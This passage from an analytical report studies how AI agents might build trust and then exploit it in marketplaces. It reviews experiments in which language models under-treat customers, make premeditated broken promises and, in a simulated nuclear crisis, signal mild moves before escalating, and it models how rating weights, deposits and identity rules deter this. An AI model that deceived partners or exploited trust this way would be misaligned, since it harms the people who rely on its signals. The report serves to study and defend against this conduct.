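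A consumer who has a big problem but gets the cheap treatment receives nothing and still has to pay. The consumer notices the failure, so they can choose another expert next time if the experts are recognisable. Experts kept the same label throughout the game in half of the conditions, while in the other half the labels changed at random between rounds. Even with fixed labels, consumers knew only their own experience with an expert, because the market had no public score.

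Experts instructed to maximise their own payoff chose the cheap treatment for nearly every big problem, from the first round to the last. They chose before they knew which consumers would come, and the program applied their choices to every consumer who did, so these choices are better evidence of conduct than answers to a hypothetical question.

The experts lost little by cheating, because consumers paid attention mainly to prices and kept returning to cheap experts who had failed them. With fixed labels, the four consumers together earned 55 over the game, about half of the 102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. With changing labels, they earned 160. Consumers could choose their experts but didn't use that choice to punish fraud, so the experts had little reason to build a reputation.

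When the experts had no stated objective, however, consumers earned more with fixed labels than with changing ones (184 against 103). Experts were also about six percentage points less likely, on average, to under-treat big problems when consumers could recognise individual experts. But under-treatment rose by about 0.4 percentage points per round with fixed labels, or roughly five points over the whole game, while it fell slightly with changing labels.

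This trend comes closest of all the language-model results to passing the test for milking, because the experts committed more fraud over time, and only where consumers could recognise them. But the increase was small and started from an already high rate. It also followed the round number rather than the expert's standing with each consumer. The experts knew that the game would end after round 16, so they may have had less and less to lose, whether or not any consumer trusted them.

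Instructions mattered much more than recognition. Experts told to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff of both sides, rarely under-treated anyone. However, the fairness instruction led many experts to use the expensive treatment on small problems, apparently because this brought the two sides' payoffs closer together.

### Plans and broken promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested whether agents plan to break their word. They put GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five, over ten rounds of six games. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. Afterwards, it gave every other agent a private trust score from 1 to 5, which it saw again before the next round. The researchers ran 126 combinations of games and models, 20 times each.

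In this study, a broken promise counts as premeditated if the agent announced one action while already planning another, and then broke the announcement. When all five agents ran on the same model, more than 90 per cent of broken promises were premeditated in the games where agents broke promises most. The rate varied widely between games, and was only 4.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where all players lose unless at least one of them volunteers.

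The design probably raises these rates. When an agent writes its plan, it has to state separately what it will do and what it will announce, which suggests that the two can differ. The agent then sees its plan again before the final choice, so an agent that merely tends to be consistent with its earlier text would count as having premeditated its deception.

A broken promise can also be harmless. In the diner's dilemma, five diners split the bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, although all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. Llama agents playing together ordered something other than what they had announced 98 per cent of the time, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each per round, almost the full payoff from cooperation. GPT-5.2 agents did so about as often but ordered the expensive dish, and earned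 only 2.00.

The timing of broken promises is more useful for detecting milking, because an agent that built trust and then exploited it would keep its promises early and break them later. The table shows the share of announcements that agents broke in some of the groups that ran on a single model.

| Model and game | First round | Second round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, diner's dilemma | 100% | 6% | 21% |
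| GPT-5.2, diner's dilemma | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2, shared fund | 97% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, shared fund | 89% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2, volunteer's dilemma | 10% | 19% | 33% |

In most groups, agents broke at least as many promises at the start as they did later. GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma is the clear exception, but its growing dishonesty doesn't look like a profitable plan. Almost none of it was premeditated, and the agents' average payoff fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last. Agents didn't cheat much more in the last round of any game, but the prompts Shi and colleagues used didn't tell them how many rounds there would be, so an agent that intended to cheat at the end would not have known when to do it.

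Agents that became more honest did not always become more cooperative. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents soon announced truthfully in most rounds that they would order the expensive dish, and they kept ordering it. Their average trust in each other rose from 1.0 to 2.9, while their payoff stayed at 2.00. In this experiment, a higher trust score meant only that an agent did what it announced, so an agent could earn a good score while treating the others badly.

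Shi and colleagues found larger losses when they mixed models. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agent earned 0.82 and the others earned 2.37. The researchers suggest that Llama takes announcements as commitments, while the other models treat them as non-binding. These gaps appeared in the first round, so the Claude and GPT-5.2 agents were profiting from trust they hadn't earned, which isn't milking. Llama agents didn't always earn less, however. Two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 more per round than the others.

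Some language models do not often exploit a trusting partner. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) found that small models exploited their partners in fewer than 11 per cent of rounds. The game had no reputation score and did not let players choose their partners.

### Trust spent on coercion

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) does report an agent that was reliable on small matters and deceptive on large ones, like the enemy adviser in Sobel's model. In the experiment, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each side publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and Payne scored their severity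 on a scale that ended at 1,000.

At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. But it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones. In one game, it signalled nuclear posturing (a score of 175) and instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike (850). Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust when little was at stake and exploited it when the stakes were high.

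If so, Claude used its opponent's trust to coerce it. Unlike a partner in an ordinary market, who can see the terms of a hard demand and go elsewhere, a rival state can't leave the crisis. It can only prepare for what it expects, and an opponent that believed Claude's mild signal would have prepared for too little. The threat itself might not have achieved much, since Payne found that threats in these games led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

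The percentages alone don't establish that Claude had such a plan, because they group turns by the severity of the action. Suppose an agent always announces a mild step, then chooses at random between that step and a severe one. All of its mild actions will match its signals and all of its severe actions will exceed them, even though it never tried to build trust. Gemini exceeded its signals at every level, so the pattern isn't automatic, which is some evidence against this explanation.

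Claude didn't mention its credibility when it explained the nuclear threat. It wrote that its territorial and military position was catastrophic and that accepting its losses would set off further ones. An agent that escalates whenever it is losing badly could act the same way with no reputation at all. The threat also came on turn 40, the last turn the simulation allowed, although the scenario had no announced deadline and Claude may not have known the game was about to end.

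Claude's standing suffered little. Opponents rated its recent signals highly credible in 51 per cent of their assessments and not credible in only 8 per cent. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude went further than it had announced but attributed this to poor self-calibration. An opponent that mistakes deception for incompetence may still expect the agent's next signal to be sincere, which makes the deception easier to repeat.

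Payne also describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting a reputation for restraint. In one game with a deadline, it acted cautiously for 18 turns, often doing less than it had announced. On turn 19, it announced and chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accident rule then escalated to full nuclear war. Gemini had predicted only conventional force, because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to carry out its warnings.

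GPT-5.2 did what it had announced, and its record of bluffing misled Gemini, so this was not milking in the usual sense. GPT-5.2 may have attacked because of the deadline, without planning to exploit that record. It lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one, and it chose far more severe actions when time was short.

A researcher could test whether either model was exploiting its reputation by replaying the same crises with the opponent's memory of past signals erased. In Payne's simulation, that memory fades with time, but major betrayals stay prominent. All the games used this rule, so they can't show whether a longer or shorter memory would have made the models more honest.

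## How much should a score weight recent conduct?

A platform has to decide how far each new rating should move an agent's reputation score. If one rating moves it very little, an agent with a long good record can cheat many times before buyers notice. If one rating moves it a lot, a single mistake can ruin an honest agent, and a dishonest agent can repair its score with a few good sales. A simple updating rule quantifies both problems.

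### What one act of cheating costs

Suppose that each sale ends with a rating of 1 for good conduct or 0 for cheating. The platform then updates the score by this rule:

new score = (1 − w) × old score + w × latest rating

Here w is the weight of the newest rating. The agent earns v times its score in each period, so v is its income per period with a perfect score. Cheating immediately earns it an extra g.

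A 0 in place of a 1 makes the next score lower by w. Every later rating then replaces a share w of the score, so the difference shrinks to w(1 − w) after one more period, w(1 − w)² after two, and so on. Discounted to the day of the fraud, the lost income is

vwβ + vw(1 − w)β² + vw(1 − w)²β³ + … = vwβ/(1 − β + βw).

The agent does better to stay honest if this cost is larger than g. With v = 1, the cost takes these values:

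| Weight of the newest rating | β = 0.8 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

At β = 0.9, a fraud that gains g = 0.6 is profitable when the weight w is 0.1 but not when it is 0.5. The smallest weight that deters it is g(1 − β)/(β(v − g)), or about 0.17.

If the agent did not discount the future, the losses would add up to v at any weight. A larger w makes the agent lose the same income sooner, which matters a lot to an impatient agent but very little to a patient one. No weight can therefore make a fraud cost more than βv, which is slightly less than one period's income. In Gatta and colleagues' baseline, one theft brings in as much as 11.7 periods of fees, so a score of this kind could not deter it.

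The cost falls further if buyers miss some frauds. When they detect three in ten, as in Arcaklioglu and Eksin's main case, the expected cost at w = 0.5 and β = 0.9 falls from 0.82 to 0.25.

### Why a long good record is cheap to spend

The simplest score is the average of all the ratings an agent has received. The newest of n ratings has a weight of 1/n, so each rating matters less as the record grows. At β = 0.9 and v = 1, cheating on the first sale reduces the agent's later income by 2.30. The loss falls to 0.56 with nine earlier ratings, 0.15 with fifty, and 0.02 with five hundred.

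An agent that gains 0.6 from each fraud would therefore deliver honestly on its first nine sales and cheat on every sale after that. A lifetime average produces this one-off milking because the penalty for a fraud keeps shrinking while the gain stays the same. With a fixed weight of 0.17 or more, the penalty is as large after five hundred sales as after nine, and the same agent stays honest.

### Why cycles need a growing gain

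With a fixed weight, an agent loses the same amount from a fraud whatever its score. If the gain from cheating is also the same at every score, the agent makes the same comparison in every period, so it is either always honest or always dishonest. Timing its frauds doesn't help the agent, because its average score over a full cycle equals its share of honest sales. A seller that alternates between ten honest sales and ten frauds has an average score of 0.5, just like one that cheats on every second sale.

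Cycles appear when the gain from cheating grows with the score, the same condition as in Mell's model. Suppose the gain is 0.6 times the score, w = 0.1 and β = 0.9. With a perfect score, the agent gains 0.6 from a fraud and loses 0.47 of ordinary income, so it does better to cheat at least occasionally. Below a score of 0.79, the gain is less than 0.47, but the loss is still at least 0.47 because a lower score also makes later frauds less profitable. The agent therefore stays honest and rebuilds its score until cheating is profitable again.

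The platform can stop this cycle by choosing a weight that deters fraud at a perfect score, where the gain from fraud is largest. In this example that weight is again 0.17.

### What a short memory costs

If one rating in ten is wrong, an honest agent's score averages 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(w/(2 − w)). The table shows how this noise grows with the weight, and how fast a score falls and recovers when the ratings are accurate.

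| Weight | Standard deviation with 10% mistakes | Frauds that take a perfect score to 0.5 or below | Honest sales that take a score from 0 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 69 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 1 | 4 |

At w = 0.5, one mistaken rating is enough to push an honest agent's score below one half, so the score is that low a tenth of the time. At w = 0.1, the score almost never falls below one half.

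A large weight exposes a cheater quickly, but it also lets the cheater recover quickly. A seller with a score of zero needs four honest sales to get back to 0.9 at w = 0.5, and 22 at w = 0.1. In the three-score market, one extra period of recovery was enough to make honesty the better plan.

Rating mistakes also weaken the deterrent. If a tenth of honest sales get a bad rating and a tenth of frauds get a good one, cheating lowers the expected rating by 0.8 instead of 1. The weight needed to deter a gain of 0.6 then rises from about 0.17 to 0.33, which makes the score even noisier.

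### Heavier weights for bad ratings

A platform can expose frauds quickly and still make recovery slow if it gives bad ratings more weight than good ones. Suppose a bad rating has a weight of 0.5 and a good one 0.1. One fraud then cuts a perfect score to 0.5, and each honest sale closes only a tenth of the remaining gap to a perfect score. At β = 0.9 and v = 1, the seller loses 0.45/(1 − 0.81) = 2.37 from the fraud, whereas with equal weights the loss could never exceed 0.9.

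The cost of cheating now rises with the score, from 0.47 at a score of zero to 2.37 at a perfect score, so these weights are well suited to markets where trust makes cheating more profitable. If the gain from cheating is proportional to the score, the weights keep the agent honest as long as cheating at a perfect score gains less than 2.37.

They work less well against an agent that never intends to be honest again. Each further fraud lowers its score by less, because there is less left to lose. If every fraud gains the same amount at any score, an agent with a perfect score does better by cheating forever once that gain exceeds 0.82, the same limit as when all ratings have a weight of 0.5. An agent with a ruined score has even less reason to reform. With a gain of 0.6 per fraud, cheating forever from a score of zero is worth 6, while staying honest forever is worth 4.7.

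This protection also lowers honest agents' scores. If a tenth of an honest agent's sales get a bad rating by mistake, its score averages 0.64 instead of 0.90. Equally honest agents can also get very different scores through luck, averaging 0.79 if 5 per cent of their sales are wrongly rated bad and 0.44 if 20 per cent are. Buyers who know the rule can allow for this, but they can no longer read the score as the share of sales that go well.

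The mistakes also reduce the penalty for cheating, because the typical honest agent no longer has a perfect score to lose. At the average score of 0.64, the penalty for a fraud is about 1.28, still well above the 0.74 that a weight of 0.5 for all ratings would give with the same mistakes.

### Heavier weights for large sales

If all ratings have equal weight, a seller can build a good score by delivering forty phone cases, then take payment for a laptop and never send it. The platform can counter this by giving the rating of a large sale more weight, whether good or bad. If ordinary sales have weight w and the large sale has weight W, cheating on the large sale costs the seller vβW/(1 − β + βw).

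With w = 0.05, W = 0.5 and β = 0.9, that cost is 3.1 times v. A small w normally lowers the cost of fraud, but here it raises it, because later phone case sales repair the damage from the laptop sale more slowly. An honest agent that makes mistakes on 10 per cent of sales still averages 0.9 under this rule, provided that mistakes are equally common on large and small sales. However, its score becomes less stable, because a mistake on a large sale cuts it almost in half.

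This rule requires the platform to know which sales offer the largest gain from cheating. Price is a reasonable guide for phones and laptops, but a poor one for a cheap task that gives an agent access to valuable data.

### How long to keep a rating

Some marketplaces show a seller's average rating over a fixed number of recent transactions instead of gradually fading old ratings. In *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, Aperjis and Johari look for the window that keeps a seller truthful under the widest range of conditions. They find that longer windows tend to make patient sellers more truthful and higher-quality sellers less truthful. A platform that uses one window for everyone may therefore have to choose which of these sellers to keep truthful.

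The linear model gives only part of this result. For a window of N ratings, a fraud costs vβ(1 − β^N)/(N(1 − β)), which falls as N grows, but only slowly for patient agents. A longer window can improve a patient seller's conduct only through something the model leaves out. One possibility is that buyers pay more for a good score when it rests on more evidence. But a longer record can also make buyers more tolerant of a single bad rating, as it did in Pei's market.

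Gradual fading has a small advantage over a window in the linear model. An average of the last 19 ratings is exactly as noisy as a gradually fading score with w = 0.1. At β = 0.9, the penalty for a fraud is larger under gradual fading (0.47) than under the window (0.41), because fading concentrates the damage in the periods just after the fraud.

In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021) argue that platforms should keep bad ratings for a long time and good ones only briefly. In their main model, sellers don't choose their quality, which occasionally changes at random. Buyers leave accurate ratings and will pay what they expect a seller's product to be worth.

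If the average seller isn't worth buying from, a permanent record eventually destroys this market. Every good seller turns bad at some point, makes a sale and gets a bad rating. From then on, buyers think it is no more likely to be good than the average seller, so they don't buy from it. Without sales, it can't show that it has improved, and in the long run nearly all sellers end up in this position.

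For example, suppose that a good product is worth 2 to a buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, either one costs the seller 1, and 40 per cent of sellers are good. Each seller has one chance to sell per month on average, and whether the seller is good or bad is redrawn at random about every ten months. With these invented numbers, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formulas show that the platform does best by deleting bad ratings after about seven months, and that it has to delete good ratings within about seven weeks.

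A seller with a seven-month-old bad rating has only about a 20 per cent chance of being good, so no buyer would knowingly deal with it. Once the platform deletes the rating, buyers can't distinguish this seller from others without a record. At least half of those sellers are good, so buyers are willing to buy from them, and the new ratings show which sellers have improved. If good ratings lasted longer, so many good sellers would have a visible record that fewer than half of the sellers without one would be good. Nobody would then buy from sellers without a record.

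These record lengths are meant to keep information flowing, since the main model has no fraud to deter. In an extension, sellers can pay to improve their chances of being good, and the approach still works if the cost of that effort is low enough. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo note that Elul and Gottardi (2015), who studied borrowers' incentives, recommended the opposite policy of forgetting defaults and keeping repayments on record forever.

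A long exclusion can also strongly deter fraud. If a bad rating shut an agent out for seven periods, an agent with β = 0.9 would lose 4.7 times v by committing fraud, about five times the maximum loss under equal weights. But an honest agent with a 10 per cent mistake rate would then trade in only 59 per cent of periods. It would also have an incentive to come back under a new name.

### Ratings that motivate effort

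*Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2021) asks which rating makes a worker try hardest. The market can't observe effort, and it pays the worker in advance based on its estimate of the worker's skill. Skill drifts over time, so older output is less informative about current skill.

Full disclosure can remove a worker's reason to make an effort. Hörner and Lambert give an example with one measure that depends only on effort and another that depends only on skill. If the market sees both, effort can't change the market's beliefs about skill, so the worker makes none. If the market sees only the sum of the two, the worker can appear more skilled by trying harder. By the same logic, a platform that publishes a detailed breakdown of an agent's record could weaken the agent's incentive to make an effort.

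The best rating has a belief term and an incentive term, and the two fade at different speeds. The belief term fades at a rate κ, the speed at which old output loses its value as evidence of present skill. When the market sees only the current rating, the incentive term fades at the worker's discount rate, r. If output is the only measure, output from t units of time ago has a weight proportional to

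e^(−κt) + c × e^(−rt), where c = √r(1 − √r)/(κ − √r).

The unit of time is set so that skill drifts back towards its average at a rate of 1. For a fairly patient worker with r = 0.25 and κ = 2, c is about 0.17. Output from two units ago then has about 10 per cent of the weight of new output, compared with 2 per cent in a rating meant only to inform. The rating responds quickly to recent work and also has a long memory, a combination that a single w can't provide.

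For an impatient worker, the incentive term can be negative. With r = 4 and κ = 5, good output from more than about 0.4 time units ago lowers the rating. Hörner and Lambert compare this to judging managers against last year's results. A seller rated this way could not rely on a long good record, because past success would raise the standard it has to meet. It might also hold back in a good year to avoid raising that standard, a known problem with managers' bonuses.

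### Counting ratings or counting days

In all of these rules, the designer must choose whether ratings age with each new rating or with the passage of time. According to *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026), Jøsang and Ismail's original beta reputation system does the former. It multiplies each rating by a forgetting factor, λ, once for every rating that follows. In a long record, the newest rating then carries 1 − λ of the total weight, so λ = 0.9 corresponds to w = 0.1.

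Chard and colleagues' own system, Cairn, gives ratings less weight as time passes. Software agents use it to look up the reputation of a tool, a data source or another agent before relying on it, and to submit a rating afterwards. For each agent, Cairn keeps a good count, a, and a bad count, b, which both start at 1. A perfect rating adds 1 to a, the worst rating adds 1 to b, and an intermediate rating splits the 1 between them. The amount by which each count exceeds 1 halves every three days.

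The basic score is a/(a + b). Cairn then moves it towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. If n is the total of both counts above their starting values, the published score is

n/(n + 3) × a/(a + b) + 3/(n + 3) × 0.5.

An agent with fifty fresh good ratings has a = 51 and b = 1, and a published score of 0.95. If it then fails ten jobs within an hour, its score is still 0.81. The score falls to 0.5 only after fifty failures, because an hour's decay removes only about 1 per cent of the good evidence. With λ = 0.9, seven failures would bring the score down to 0.5, regardless of how long the good record was or how fast the agent worked.

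Busier agents can cheat more before their scores collapse. With steady business, Cairn's counts hold about 4.3 days' worth of ratings. An agent that completes fifty jobs a day therefore has about 216 good ratings, and could fail at that many jobs in a rapid burst before its score fell to 0.5. Decay by elapsed time gives little protection against software agents that can complete many deals in minutes.

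Ageing by the number of ratings has the opposite weakness. An agent that has just cheated on one large job can dilute the bad rating with a few dozen small, honest jobs in an afternoon. An agent that stops trading keeps its old score indefinitely, even if someone has since replaced the model behind it. A platform could combine the two methods by letting ratings fade with time and limiting how many count. If each new rating made up at least a twentieth of the updated score, fourteen failures in a row would bring a perfect score down to half or less, however quickly they came.

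Elapsed-time decay also changes the scores of agents that do nothing. After twelve idle days, the agent with fifty good ratings falls from 0.95 to 0.66, while an agent with twenty failures and no successes rises from 0.10 to 0.44. Seasonal sellers therefore lose good scores they deserve, and cheaters can improve theirs by waiting.

### Tests against scripted cheaters

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn in a simulation where agents choose a partner, give it a job and rate the result. Some agents followed a script called camouflage, doing a fixed number of jobs correctly and then failing every later one. Cairn detected 95 per cent of these agents within the simulated period, and the rest when the researchers extended the run.

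Detected agents eventually got work again when other agents chose partners with a probability proportional to their scores. A detected agent got little work at first, so the evidence against it decayed. It then got new jobs, failed at them and was caught again. Under this rule, a cheater can repeat its fraud without having to rebuild its reputation through honest work, the hard part of a build-then-exploit cycle.

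The 95 per cent figure measures eventual detection, not how many jobs the agents spoiled first. The scripted agents also turned bad only once and ignored their scores. An agent that stopped cheating just before its score fell too far would be harder to catch.

How partners use the scores also affects detection. Chard and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed liars and false accusations. For agents that always gave wrong answers, F1 was 1.00 when partners chose at random and 0.94 when they favoured higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when partners refused every agent whose score was below 0.5 or rested on too little evidence. The refused agents got no more work, so Cairn received no further evidence against them. The low F1 doesn't mean that partners suffered more, since refused agents couldn't give them wrong answers. But strict refusal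 also keeps out honest newcomers and agents that have improved, much like the permanent records in Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model.

Another test involved slander, with dishonest raters giving everyone the worst rating. They did little damage while they were a minority, but once they were almost as numerous as honest raters, nearly every honest agent looked bad. Under Cairn, a single false rating lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.50 to 0.46. Under the rule that gives bad ratings a weight of 0.5, the same rating would lower it to 0.25. Heavy penalties for bad ratings are therefore safest where rivals can't easily submit false ones.

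Treating good and bad ratings equally helps make Cairn's scores accurate. For agents that failed at random, the final scores differed from their true success rates by only 0.017 on average. Many proposed systems have not been tested this way. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for language-model agents that also gives recent conduct more weight. Its experiments measured how well the system detects attacks and how quickly it records evidence, but did not test whether the weighting helps.

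None of these rules works when ratings arrive late. Kerr and Cohen's scripted seller cheats for 15 days, and buyers take 14 days to notice. If it makes one sale a day, the first bad rating arrives on the last day of cheating, so at least 14 of the 15 defrauded buyers see a spotless record. The seller then abandons its accounts. If it stayed in the market instead, with w = 0.1 and a daily β of 0.9, the delay alone would reduce the cost of a fraud from 0.47 to 0.12. Even raising w to 1 would increase that cost only to 0.23.

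## What prevents milking where score weighting is not enough?

A lower score hurts an agent only by reducing its future business, so no weighting of ratings can deter an agent that is about to leave the market, can return under a new identity, or can gain more from a single theft than from all its later business. In these cases, a platform has to limit what the agent can take, penalize it directly for cheating, or tie its record to something it can't easily replace.

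### Limits on how much an agent can take

In the three-score market, an agent with a perfect score earns 2 from honesty and 6 from cheating, but at β = 0.9 cheating also reduces its later income by 2.61. The cycle is therefore less profitable than honesty once cheating earns less than about 4.6 (2 + 2.61).

A cap on deal size can achieve this only if the agent keeps most of its honest income. If the cap reduces the profits from honesty and cheating at score 2 by the same proportion, cheating still earns three times as much as honesty, and the agent has less to lose when its score falls, so cheating pays however low the cap is. Splitting large orders works better. A client who buys a $3,000 report in ten parts, and pays for each part only after receiving the one before, never has more than $300 at risk, and the supplier can still earn the full profit.

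The limit has to cover all of an agent's open deals together, since an agent that takes one $300 instalment from each of a hundred clients still leaves with $30,000. Some jobs can't be split. For example, an agent that needs a database password to do its work can copy the whole database on the first day. Limits that rise with an agent's record also keep honest newcomers on small jobs for longer.

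### Deposits and the chance of detection

A stake is a deposit that an agent forfeits if it is found to have cheated, so it directly reduces the gain from cheating. In the three-score market, forfeiting about 1.4 with certainty has the same effect as lowering the gain from 6 to 4.6. An agent that is leaving has no later income to lose, so its forfeit must cover the whole difference of 4 between what it earns by cheating and by being honest. The platform must also hold the deposit until buyers have had time to discover a fraud.

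The deposit has to be larger if some frauds go undetected. Suppose the platform detects a fraud with probability p, and an undetected fraud affects neither the deposit nor the score. To deter fraud, the deposit must then be at least 4/p − 2.61 for an agent that intends to stay and at least 4/p for one that is leaving.

| Chance of detection | Deposit for an agent that stays | Deposit for an agent that leaves |
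|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 8 |
| 30% | 10.7 | 13.3 |
| 10% | 37.4 | 40 |

These deposits can drive honest agents away. If tying up money costs 5 per cent per period, a deposit of 37.4 costs 1.87 per period, nearly all of the 2 that an honest agent with a perfect score earns. A newcomer that starts at score 0 can expect to earn 17.1 from honest trading over its lifetime, but holding the deposit would cost it 18.7, so it would not enter. At a 30 per cent chance of detection, holding the required deposit would cost only 5.4 over its lifetime, so it would enter.

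Honest agents also lose money to false accusations. If the platform wrongly finds fraud in one honest period out of fifty, an agent with a deposit of 10.7 forfeits 0.21 per period on average, a tenth of its profit at a perfect score. Clients have a reason to make false accusations if they receive the forfeited money.

### How a stake changes temptation

Gatta and colleagues include a stake in their model of reputation as capital. The agent deposits a share κ of the volume that clients entrust to it, and always forfeits this stake if it steals. While it is honest, each deposited unit costs it an amount a per period, because it can't use that money elsewhere. Stealing therefore brings in θ − κ per unit of volume once, and honesty brings in f − aκ per unit every period.

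If scores move very slowly and a thief has to start again as a newcomer, temptation rises with reputation when

(θ − κ)(1 − β) > f − aκ.

With the baseline values of θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06, a discount factor of 0.9 and a capital cost of 5 per cent, the two sides are equal at κ = 0.2, so temptation stops rising with reputation when the stake reaches 20 per cent of volume.

A smaller stake is enough to make honesty the better choice. In the same model, an agent without a stake does best to steal when the volume is above about 0.45. A 5 per cent stake raises this threshold to 0.60, and a 10 per cent stake raises it to 0.90. At 11 per cent the threshold passes the maximum volume of 1, so the agent stays honest at every reputation.

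An agent that is leaving will not have to re-enter, so it would need a stake of about 67 per cent. The required stake also rises if the platform can't always prove the theft. Suppose a thief always has to restart but forfeits its stake only with probability p. A larger stake then slows the rise in temptation only if p is greater than a/(1 − β), which is one half in this example. At p = 0.75, the turning point moves from a stake of 20 per cent to one of 40 per cent.

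A 20 per cent stake costs an honest agent 0.01 per unit of volume, which is a sixth of its fee. Gatta and colleagues show that if the capital cost exceeds 1 − β, a larger stake can increase a busy agent's temptation to steal. In their slow-moving limit, a larger stake never makes stealing the best choice where honesty was better before, as long as honest business still covers the cost of the stake. They leave open what happens with stakes larger than that.

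They also prove that a larger stake never improves the quality a permanently honest agent provides, and may lower it. The stake makes each unit of business less profitable, so the agent gains less from attracting more business. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. A platform could also pay a return on the deposit, or accept assets with few other uses. However, an asset that is useful only on the platform may be worth little by the time the agent forfeits it.

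A stake set as a share of volume is small for newcomers, who do little business. A fixed deposit of the same total value would burden them most.

### The price of a new identity

The extra unpaid period that made honesty the better plan in the three-score market works only if the cheater has to wait through it. If cheaters can start building a score as soon as they open a new account, they can skip that period by abandoning the old one. Building trust and then exploiting it becomes profitable again.

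Gatta and colleagues cite Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) among the works that emphasise this weakness of reputation. One remedy is to treat every newcomer poorly at first or charge them an entry fee. If the platform imposed the extra unpaid period on all new accounts, an honest newcomer's expected income would fall from 17.1 to 15.4. An entry fee of 1.6 would also deter the cheater and cost the newcomer about as much, but it would exclude anyone who couldn't pay in advance. The platform can't solve this by refunding the fee after a few honest sales, because a cheater would collect the refund before cheating.

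Newcomers would not need to pay dues if each person could have only one identity. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes an economy whose agents belong to many different owners. Every agent traces back to a responsible human, who receives its rewards and punishments. A registrar agent provided by the system establishes who that human is, and the paper leaves the problem of an untrustworthy registrar to future work.

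Operators may also have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a register of who owns which agent would be valuable to a thief. Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a draft standard for checking agents, proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof can keep an operator's passport private, but someone still has to check that the passport is genuine.

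### What the Ethereum standards secure

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared ledger on which programs can hold and pay out money without a bank. Two draft standards for agents on Ethereum deal with parts of the milking problem. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) defines registries for agents' identities, feedback about them and independent checks of their work.

In the 2025 draft, each agent has a number, and nobody can delete the public entries that point to its feedback, but an operator can register another agent. Gatta and colleagues therefore conclude that the standard gives an agent a lasting identity on the blockchain but doesn't tie it to anyone who can be held responsible. De Rossi and colleagues also leave the calculation of scores and the forfeiting of stakes to other services.

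In that draft, an agent authorises a client to leave feedback when it accepts the client's job. An agent that planned a fraud could try to withhold this authorisation, so a careful client would check for it before paying. In the later version, according to the vendor RNWY, anyone except the agent's owner can post feedback. This prevents the agent from blocking feedback but makes fake reviews easier. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation of a programming library, notes that software must therefore specify whose reviews to count when it requests a summary. That protects a client only if the client already knows which reviewers to trust.

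In the later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an identity is also a token that its owner can transfer. An honest operator could therefore sell a well-rated agent to a buyer who wants to milk its reputation. RNWY notes that a transfer clears the agent's registered payment address, so an attentive client might notice that the owner has changed.

Reputation records are also split across blockchains, so an agent that ruined its score on one could continue with a clean score on another. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, counts about 200,000 agents on more than 23 blockchains, with about 194,000 pieces of feedback tied to separate registries. Its author runs one agent with three identities and three scores, and nothing on the blockchains proves that they belong to the same agent.

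Under *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a client locks the price of a job in escrow, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator named at the start either pays the agent or refunds the client. If the evaluator does neither by a deadline, the client can recover the money. An agent therefore can't take payment for a week of orders and disappear, whatever its score.

Escrow protects only the money locked in it. Crapis and colleagues give the example of an agent that converts one currency into another. The client locks the agent's fee in escrow but hands over the money to be converted before the agent delivers anything. An agent that disappears might give up a $20 fee and keep $10,000 of the client's money. For jobs like this, the client still has to rely on the agent's reputation or a stake.

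The evaluator's decision is final, and Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily. The client may act as evaluator, in which case it can inspect good work and then refuse to pay. In the sample program that accompanies the standard, an outside evaluator has an incentive to approve bad work, because it earns its fee only when it approves.

In an online discussion of *ERC-8183*, a participant defended a scheme that would assign evaluators partly at random and make them deposit a stake. A client couldn't choose a friendly evaluator in advance, and an evaluator that was consistently bad would lose money. As the participant acknowledged, that loss has to exceed the gain from corruption. The scheme also still needs someone to judge which evaluators were bad.

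### Penalties based on complaints

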